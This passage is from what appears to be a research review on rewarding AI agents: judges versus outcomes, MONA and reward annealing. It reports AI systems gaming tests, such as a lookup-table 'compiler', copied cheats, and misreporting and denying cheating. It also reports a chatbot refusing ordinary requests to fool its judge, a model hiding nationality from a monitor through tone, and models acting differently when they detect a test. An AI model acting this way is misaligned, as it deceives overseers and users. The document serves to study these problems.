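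A test in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) was more favourable to judges. It inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge given only the customer's request and that reply could not detect them. It flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of these four kinds and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

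In Advani's study, by contrast, telling judges to go through the conversation turn by turn hardly helped. Single faults in otherwise perfect scripted runs are probably easier to find than the mistakes that agents make on their own. Both results show why developers should test a judge on successful attempts as well as failed ones, since a judge that flags half of all attempts at random will catch about half of the failures even though it can't tell them from successes.

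### Fitting a judge's rubric to known outcomes

Recorded results can be used to train a classifier, and they might also improve the instructions for a judge. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tested the second use with a method called RubricForge in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*.

The method starts with a general rubric and a set of attempts whose results are known. The judge scores some of the attempts, and the program collects those it got wrong. An AI model uses the mistakes and the correct results to revise the rubric. The program repeats this many times and keeps the version whose scores best match a separate set of known results. The judge then uses this fixed rubric to score new attempts without access to the database.

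For customer-service tasks, the final rubric had five criteria, such as whether the agent had verified the order and whether it had fulfilled the request. The researchers tested it on 62 new attempts, of which 10 had succeeded and 52 had failed. The original judge wrongly passed 9 of the failures and the fitted judge passed 6. This is a reduction of one third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as "roughly half as often". In one of the three cases that only the fitted judge caught, the booking tool returned a payment error but the agent told the customer that the booking was successful.

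Overall agreement with the true results rose from 72.6 to 77.4 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. A judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have scored 83.9 per cent, because most attempts failed. Each judge recognised only 2 of the 10 real successes.

Using the fitted judge's verdicts as rewards would mostly reinforce failed attempts, because 6 of the 8 attempts it passed were failures. The original judge was even worse, with 9 failures among its 11 passes. On a second set of tasks, in which agents shopped online, the fitted judge passed 22 of 47 failures and the original passed 23. The agent and judge were the same fairly small model (7 billion parameters), so a stronger judge might gain more from this method.

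A rubric fitted to a few cases can also seem more accurate than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers adjusted until it agreed with human labels on 80 per cent of a small set of software projects. On the full set of 54 projects, it agreed with the labels on only 51.9 per cent.

The paper also shows that a judge's preferences can be exploited quickly without training. Its judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. A program for improving the agent's instructions detected this and added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard paragraph full of those words. The scores rose, although the paragraph contributed nothing of value.

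### What happens when a judge's errors enter training

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of an agent to operate Android phones, changing only the source of the reward. For one version, a program inspected the state of a simulated phone after each attempt. For the other three, a judge decided from screenshots whether the agent had succeeded. These three used the same judging method with different AI models.

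| Source of reward | Agreement with human labels | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-checking program | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen as judge | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The GPT-5-mini judge was only 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the program, but the agent trained with the judge had a 9.2-point lower success rate on the easy tasks. Part of this gap may arise because the final test used the same executable state-checking program that was used to train the best agent. That program missed about 13 per cent of the attempts that people considered successful, so the agent trained with it could have learned to satisfy the program's own standards. The study also does not show how the agents would perform for real phone owners.

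The two least accurate judges made different mistakes. When GPT-5.2 passed an attempt, it was right 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.2 per cent for Qwen, but Qwen recognised more of the real successes. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better on the easy tasks, which fits the theory that rewarding bad work does more damage than missing good work. This is only weak support, because the comparison used each agent's best result during training, and the two agents were level on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

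### When a stronger judge is fooled as well

A natural way to improve a judge is to let it reason before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason first with judges that score immediately. They used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and had it rate answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to predict these ratings, then trained chatbots to get high scores from the smaller judges. Finally, they used gpt-oss-120b to rate the chatbots' answers.

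When judges scored immediately, the chatbots learned to get nearly full marks from the judge that trained them. The larger model's ratings rose and then fell, which is typical of reward hacking. Bigger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Detailed rubrics and a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's original behaviour did not prevent it either.

The highest-scoring chatbot trained with reasoning judges learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay about good habits, and to add text that led the judge to rate the refusal as correct. The researchers found this consistently in the 100 or so answers they inspected. Before they read the answers, the reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem, because the larger model's scores for chatbots trained with them kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster.

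The trick also worked on judges that were not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the chatbot beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers rewrote GPT-4.1's instructions several times to warn against this kind of answer, but it still failed to detect it.

Testing the judges on ordinary answers would not have revealed the danger. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the larger model, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9, but the chatbots trained with them turned out very different.

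The experiment also shows a risk in calibrating a cheap judge to an expensive one, as Landesberg and Narayan did with GPT-5. If both judges overrate the same text, their scores will agree while quality collapses. People discovered the problem in this experiment by reading the answers, but a simple record of whether users got the text they had asked for would probably have revealed it too.

### Showing the judge what happened next

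A judge can also give better rewards if it sees the consequences of the agent's work before rating it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise customers. A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation has not yet used the product, so the rating depends partly on how good the customer expects it to be. The chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating the product's quality.

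In what the paper calls foresight feedback, the customer uses beliefs that the chatbot has just influenced to estimate the total value they will get from what happens after the conversation. With hindsight feedback, the customer learns what happened before making the estimate. If a real trial would be too slow or risky, another model can simulate the consequences without seeing what the chatbot said. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot can't improve a product's simulated performance by praising it.

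Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how long to wait. Suppose the customer gives feedback after seeing *N* steps of the consequences, and each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before. When the customer compares two experiences, the error from ignoring everything after step *N* is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where *r_max* and *r_min* are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. If *γ* is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, this limit is 9 when *N* is 0, about 1.1 when *N* is 20 and about 0.05 when *N* is 50. Longer hindsight can therefore bring the comparison as close as one likes to the full result. The proof assumes that the customer sees accurate consequences and tends to prefer the experience with the higher total value.

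In the experiments, the chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The true value of the conversation was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product did not meet the requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if a customer paid $1,250 for a suitable television when another was available for $1,000, the value was 0.8.

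A larger AI model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbots on its preferences. For one group of chatbots, it judged straight after the customer's decision. For the other, it first learned whether the product met the requirement. The results for a chatbot based on Llama 2, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1, were:

| Feedback used in training | Average rating | True value |
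|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback got almost perfect ratings, but its true value was −0.71, which means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought a product that did not meet their requirement. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. Training with hindsight still helped when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the consequences, with a true value of +0.12.

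The researchers then tested two chatbots based on Llama 3 with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked one of the chatbots about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service out of 5. The average ratings were almost identical, at 3.74 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight.

Ratings at the end of each conversation were almost the same for the two chatbots. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The average fell to 2.65 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback but was 3.71 for the other. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64 per cent for the first chatbot and 23 per cent for the second.

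This study used real participants but simulated outcomes. Participants had assigned requirements, and the products existed only in a table, so nobody used a television at home. The study shows that people value accurate advice more once they know the facts, but it can't show whether a simulation would predict problems that appear after months of use, such as a broken screen. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated situations will need simulations that adapt to the context.

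Hindsight feedback is still a judgement, because the evaluator considers the conversation as well as the outcome. A charming chatbot could therefore earn a better rating than an equally accurate but blunt one. If the chatbot's only job were to find a suitable product at a low price, the developer could use the true value as the reward, without a judge.

### When a judge is enough

A judge can be enough when it can inspect everything that determines success, and tools let it do this for more tasks. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a move from judges that only read what they are given to judges that look for missing evidence before deciding. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges that could use tools and inspect the agent's environment had an average F1 score 0.13 higher than judges that only read text. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with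 the share of real successes it finds.

With a browser, the judge of the sign-up site could have clicked on the links it had flagged as possibly broken by two rewrites. But no tool can show how next week's visitors will respond to a new page. If the judge waits a week and looks up the number of registrations, it is using an outcome, and a short program could read the same number more reliably and with less compute.

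The judge must also use its evidence well. Before relying on one, a developer should test it on attempts with known results, including real successes and confident failures, and keep those attempts separate from any cases used to write its instructions. The acceptable error rate depends on the use. A judge that makes balanced mistakes can work well when the goal is only to rank agents. In Wang and colleagues' phone benchmark, the most accurate judge ranked agents almost exactly as human labels did.

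When judges decide rewards, it may be worth missing some good work to avoid rewarding bad work. Wang and colleagues combined the votes of six judging methods that all used GPT-5-mini. When an attempt needed at least three votes to pass, 90.0 per cent of the passes were correct and 93.3 per cent of the real successes passed. When it needed at least five, 95.1 per cent of the passes were correct, but only 67.4 per cent of the real successes passed. The stricter rule would give an agent fewer rewards to learn from, so it suits tasks on which the agent already succeeds fairly often.

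Using a judge for long training requires more caution than using it for a single evaluation, because the agent has time to find whatever the judge overlooks. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, scores rose fastest after hundreds of updates, so a check at the start could have missed the trick. If audits during training show that the judge's scores are rising but outcomes are not improving, the developer should stop training on that judge.

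## Experiments in which rewarding outcomes led to cheating or harm

Replacing a judge with a test or a sales figure does not remove the incentive to cheat. An agent can pass a test without doing the work, or it can achieve a real result by means that people object to. A better test or a better-protected record can prevent the first problem. But if an agent raises sales by lying to customers, measuring sales more carefully does not help, because the figure is already correct.

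### Programs that pass only the visible tests

Coding agents now write more code than any developer can review, so developers rely on automatic tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading those tests can be. Its 30 programming tasks ranged from a small program that reads data files (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, agents received a written specification and visible tests (59 on average), and could keep revising their programs to pass more of them. The researchers then ran hidden tests (93 on average) on each program.

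The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A hidden test does all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, so a sound program should pass both sets. The researchers' measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

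All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps between the two of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks that needed more than 25,000. However, size alone predicted the gap only loosely.

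The most blatant cheating came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a task to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run). Codex wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that only looked up the answers. This version passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run chose it because its visible score was higher. The run involved no model training, so selecting the highest scorer was enough to replace the genuine compiler with a lookup table.

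Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, but much of it looks like unfinished engineering that the visible tests did not detect.

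Extra tests seem to help when an agent could do the work but had no incentive to, and much less when the work is too hard for it. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others.

Hidden tests are also not always the best way to catch cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems they could easily cheat on, for example by editing the test files. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting the clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Spotting a table of stored answers is much easier for a judge than predicting whether a program will work.

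### Checks that accept the wrong answers

A narrow flaw in a check can change what a model learns. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explained the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A program checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train, so it also accepted an answer that listed the eastbound trains by name.

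The researchers detected these lists by renaming all the trains and cars and checking the same answer again, since renaming breaks a list of names but not a rule about red cars. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning with automatic checks, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, sometimes gave lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini gave none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest. Across all models, 40 lists appeared in the ten easier levels of the puzzle and 458 in the ten harder ones. Some of GPT-5's lists were phrased as general rules, which would make them harder for a reader to notice.

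The comparison between models does not prove that the checks caused this, so the researchers trained two copies of one model, each with a different check. The copy trained with the original check increasingly gave answers that passed only with the original names, while the copy trained with the renaming check hardly ever did. The experiment covers a single kind of puzzle, and few real tasks have such a simple fix, but it shows that closing a known loophole before training can work.

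In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of flaw. The task used access rules, which allow or block an action according to ten facts, such as who is asking and where the data will go. A small model had to give the decision and cite the facts behind it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations, a program can work out exactly which facts decided each case. The model's true score, from 0 to 1, fell if it missed a deciding fact or added irrelevant ones.

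The model began with a true score of 0.731. The researchers trained copies of it for 150 updates with the exact score or with a faulty check. Four of the results were:

| What the check rewarded | Final score from the check | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Citing enough facts to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Citing the deciding facts, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
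| Giving the correct decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second and third checks had the same weakness. A model that cites almost everything will include the facts that matter, so the model being trained learned to pad its answers. One answer from late in training cited eight facts when only three had decided the case.

Rewarding only the correct decision did not lead to padding, but the model learned almost nothing from it. The model nearly always got the decision right, so its attempts at a question usually all scored 1, which left no difference to learn from in 137 of the 150 updates. Arunkumar and colleagues call this an "outcome-only" reward, though in this report's terms it is an executable check on the final answer.

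Random errors in the check slowed improvement. Using an AI judge did no harm, probably because it only had to identify which facts the answer cited, and a formula did the rest.

Before training, the researchers tested each check on pairs of answers whose true scores they knew. They calculated

selection error = P(the check prefers the worse answer) + ½ P(the check scores them equally)

The check that rewarded citing enough facts did more damage than the one that rewarded only decisions, even though its error was lower (0.208 against 0.504, where 0 is a perfect check and 0.5 is a coin toss). It erred by overrating bad answers that the model could easily produce, which is the harmful kind of error according to Shang and colleagues' theory. The direction of a check's errors therefore matters as well as their number. The researchers could use the number and direction of errors, plus a short trial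 run showing how often all the attempts got the same score, to predict which kind of problem would appear but not how bad it would be. In ten repeat runs with the fact-citing check, the harm always appeared and was statistically clear in seven, but its size varied.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Rejecting a cheat does not always stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

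Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected, and 34 per cent cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned it down. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A gate like the one in Park and Choi's experiment undoes a bad edit, but if many agents share a log, the developer should probably remove the rejected work from the log too.

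### Passing tests and getting merged

An agent can pass every test honestly and still write code that an open-source project's maintainers would reject. Maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into the project's main version. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

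METR estimated this inconsistency by including changes written by people. According to a summary on daily.dev, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures in the main function. An earlier METR study (2025) also found formatting and code quality problems that automatic scoring missed.

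The agents in the 2026 study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

A maintainer's decision reflects what developers want better than a test score does, but these maintainers only judged whether they would merge the code. An outcome reward would have to depend on an actual merge, and preferably on whether the code was still in use some time later.

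### How often the newest models cheat

In 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, so they could recognise that users did not want them to cheat this way. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reported on five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it.

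More encouraging results came in December 2026 from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios, and covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

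The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Two Google models released in November 2026 had higher rates, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating on these tests is now rare in some of the newest models, but not in all.

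Rates also depend heavily on the test. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent among 13 frontier models from before the latest generation, so older models can also have low rates on a single benchmark.

A low cheating rate can also mean that a model has recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in the grading of an ordinary programming task, and in some runs it misreported the numbers used in its own code. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls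 it very tentative. It is a reason to test models on tasks that look like normal work, though it does not show that Gray Swan's figures are wrong.

### Training that makes models side with their grader

If the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work) rewards honesty, a model that is honest because it expects a reward behaves like one that would be honest anyway. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader.

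Researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while leadership preferred finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

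| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted, even though the leadership wanted the opposite. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

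The versions of o3 had received no safety training, so released models may behave differently. The finding is not a reason to prefer judges over outcome-based rewards, since a model can learn to serve either kind of grader. But it means developers cannot assume that good behaviour under a well-designed reward will continue when the model believes the reward has changed or nobody is measuring.

### Real gains by harmful means

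Rewarding sales can reward deception even when the sales are measured accurately. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an AI model playing 20 different people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version that the majority preferred.

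After training, the models competed against their original versions for the audience's choice. A separate AI model checked the messages for harmful content, and people confirmed its accuracy. In the table, gain is how far the trained model's win rate exceeded 50 per cent, in percentage points, and harm is the share of messages with the problem.

| Task and model | Gain (points) | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
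|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.08 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.26 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.41 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.16 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.44 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.82 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 6.64% |

Harm usually increased, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Campaign statements also contained populist rhetoric more often, and more posts encouraged harmful behaviour.

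Most of the harmful content remained uncommon, however, and the headline figures make the changes sound larger than they were. The paper reports a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media under a second training method, which also used the audience's comments, but this was an increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another. The link between gain and harm is also weak in the sales task, since Qwen misrepresented products more often despite gaining almost nothing, while Llama gained the most and its rate of misrepresentation changed little. Llama's disinformation on social media fell.

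The simulated customers never received a product, so their choices were closer to judgements of the text than to completed sales. El and Zou also tested one trained model on people, who preferred its sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). This supports the finding that training made the model more persuasive, but the participants only stated a preference and did not buy anything.

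Rewarding a later outcome can help when buyers are deceived. A business could count only sales that the customer does not return, much as Liang and colleagues improved a shopping chatbot by letting customers learn the facts before they rated it. Waiting for a later outcome does not work when the harm falls on someone else. A false claim that wins an election may never hurt the candidate, and a more accurate vote count would still reward it. The developer needs a separate rule against false claims and a person or system to enforce it.

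### The case for supervising the process

Some researchers, including Stuhlmüller and Byun in their essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), conclude that outcomes should not be the training signal at all. Under process supervision, developers reward sound steps instead of the final result. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that a model can reach the right answer to a math problem by invalid reasoning. Checking only the answer rewards the model anyway, which is one motivation for process supervision in mathematics.

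Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a version of this idea into a training method in *MONA*. They were mainly concerned about plans in which an early step makes a later reward easier to get, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the gap in monitoring. A person who looks at each step separately may not notice such a plan, and an advanced agent could find plans that no person understands.

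Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it gives each step credit for the rewards that follow it. For step *i*, the agent learns to maximise

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion. The agent learns to maximise

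rᵢ + Aᵢ

where *Aᵢ* is the overseer's estimate, made before the consequences are known, of how useful the step will be. The agent can still learn long-term plans, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 1 point for valid tests and up to 1 point for passing them. If it writes thorough tests, it earns 1 point for them, but its program passes only 60 per cent, for a total of 1.6. If it writes trivial tests, it still earns 1 point because they are technically valid, and its program passes them all, for a total of 2. Ordinary training therefore reinforces writing trivial tests. With MONA, both kinds of test earn the same reward at the first step, so the agent has no incentive to make them trivial.

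### MONA's experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tried this task with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests and poor programs that matched them. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, which makes the task somewhat artificial.

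In the second experiment, the model assessed loan applications by first rewriting each one without the applicant's nationality and then deciding from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

The model trained in the ordinary way learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through its tone. For two applications identical except for nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the English applicant's with suspicion, and the monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as was possible without that information.

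In a third experiment, an agent on a simple grid had to push one box into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, but the MONA agent did not. When the overseer's estimates were very noisy, the agent had to plan a few steps ahead to do the task at all, but the researchers could still find a planning length that gave good performance without cheating.

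Approval works only if it does not depend on what happens after the step being approved. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers based each summary's approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The trained model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the discrimination returned. Farquhar and colleagues therefore argue against using a step's actual consequences to decide whether to approve it. Their position conflicts directly with Liang and colleagues' hindsight feedback.

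### The cost of MONA and the reply from defenders of outcomes

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a good plan that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limitation with the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in one game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty producing that move. This limitation is also Silver and Sutton's main objection to rewarding an action before anyone has seen its consequences.

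Agents can also fool their overseers. MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to make each step look better than it is, and Farquhar and colleagues say that it does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could still write the expected answers into its program. Liang and colleagues' chatbots similarly misled customers by making their responses look better than they were. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight helps with this problem, but they expect other methods to detect single-step cheating more easily than they would detect a long, hidden plan.

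Defenders of outcome-based rewards can also point out that two of the three experiments did not meet the conditions for a trustworthy record. In the programming task, the agent wrote the tests that measured its success, and on the grid it could block the camera. Independent tests and a camera out of the agent's reach would have prevented those particular tricks without MONA. The loan experiment is harder to answer because the outcome data themselves rewarded discrimination, so protecting the record would have left the problem in place. But a separate program could have removed the applicant's nationality before the agent saw the application.

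These replies are strongest for current systems, where developers can usually anticipate what an agent might tamper with. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA is probably unnecessary today and advise developers to improve their monitoring first. They developed it for future agents whose plans people may be unable to understand. They also warn against including a monitor's verdict in an ordinary training reward, because a capable agent can then learn to evade the monitor, as the loan model did.

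A developer can reward different steps in different ways. Suppose the sign-up agent first writes the code that counts registrations and then redesigns the page. The developer could base the reward for the counting code only on a reviewer's approval, and the reward for the page on the registrations that follow. A high count would not raise the reward for the counting code, so training would give the agent no reason to make it overcount. The agent could still design a misleading page, so the developer would need a separate check for that.

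## Experiments that change reward weights during training

A developer can change the weights of the rewards during training instead of giving different steps different rewards. An auxiliary reward is an extra reward, from a judge or a formula, that helps an agent learn before it succeeds often enough to learn from outcomes. Annealing means gradually lowering the weight of that reward, usually to zero. Researchers have tried this in simulated sports, household tasks, document search and mathematics. Several of the experiments below show that the timing and form of a change in weights can decide whether training works, though none shifts weight from a judge to real-world outcomes.

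### When an auxiliary reward leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of auxiliary reward never changes which policy is best. The developer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which estimates how promising that situation is. Each time the agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s′*, it receives the bonus

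F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where *γ* again reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent gains when it moves somewhere more promising and pays when it moves back.

If the potential is zero once the attempt has ended, the discounted bonuses sum to −Φ(*s₀*), where *s₀* is the starting situation, because every later potential is added once and subtracted once. The agent's choices don't affect this sum, so the bonuses change every policy's total reward by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

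Suppose *γ* is 1 and a sign-up page starts with a potential of 0.2. One agent's edits change the potential to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.9. Its bonuses are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5, followed by −0.9 when the attempt ends, which add up to −0.2. Another agent makes one edit that raises the potential to 0.3 and stops. Its bonuses are +0.1 and −0.3, which also add up to −0.2. With bonuses like these, OpenAI's boat would have gained nothing by circling in the lagoon, because the bonuses in a loop that returns to the same situation add up to zero.

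Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other bonus that depends on the agent's moves will change the best policy for at least one combination of environment and true reward. A developer who knows little about the environment therefore can't be sure that such a bonus is safe.

A judge's score could take the safe form if the developer rewarded the agent for every rise in the score while it worked and subtracted all of that reward at the end. The score would then only give the agent earlier feedback on which steps were promising, and could not affect which finished page earned the most reward. Developers usually add the judge's score for the finished work to the total reward instead, so a page that gets a high score from the judge can earn more reward than a page that gets more sign-ups.

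Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, points out that the potential must also not depend on the policy. A bonus for the accuracy of the agent's own predictions breaks this condition. A score for the agent's account of its work raises a similar problem, because the agent can increase the score by writing something different.

Annealing avoids the need for the safe form, because if the auxiliary reward reaches zero, the last part of training uses only the reward the developer cares about. However, that part starts from the behaviour the auxiliary reward has already taught, and the agent may be unable to unlearn it.

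### Annealing in simulated sports

The method is older than language-model agents. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated humanoid and four-legged bodies to compete in pairs. In a sumo game, each agent tried to knock its opponent over or push it out of a ring. In a football game, one agent kicked a ball at a goal and the other defended it. The winner gained 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. An untrained humanoid can't walk, so it would almost never win by chance and would learn very little from the results alone.

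The researchers therefore began with a dense reward (one that arrives at every step) for basic skills such as standing up and moving towards the ball. The reward at step *t* was

r = α × s + (1 − α) × R

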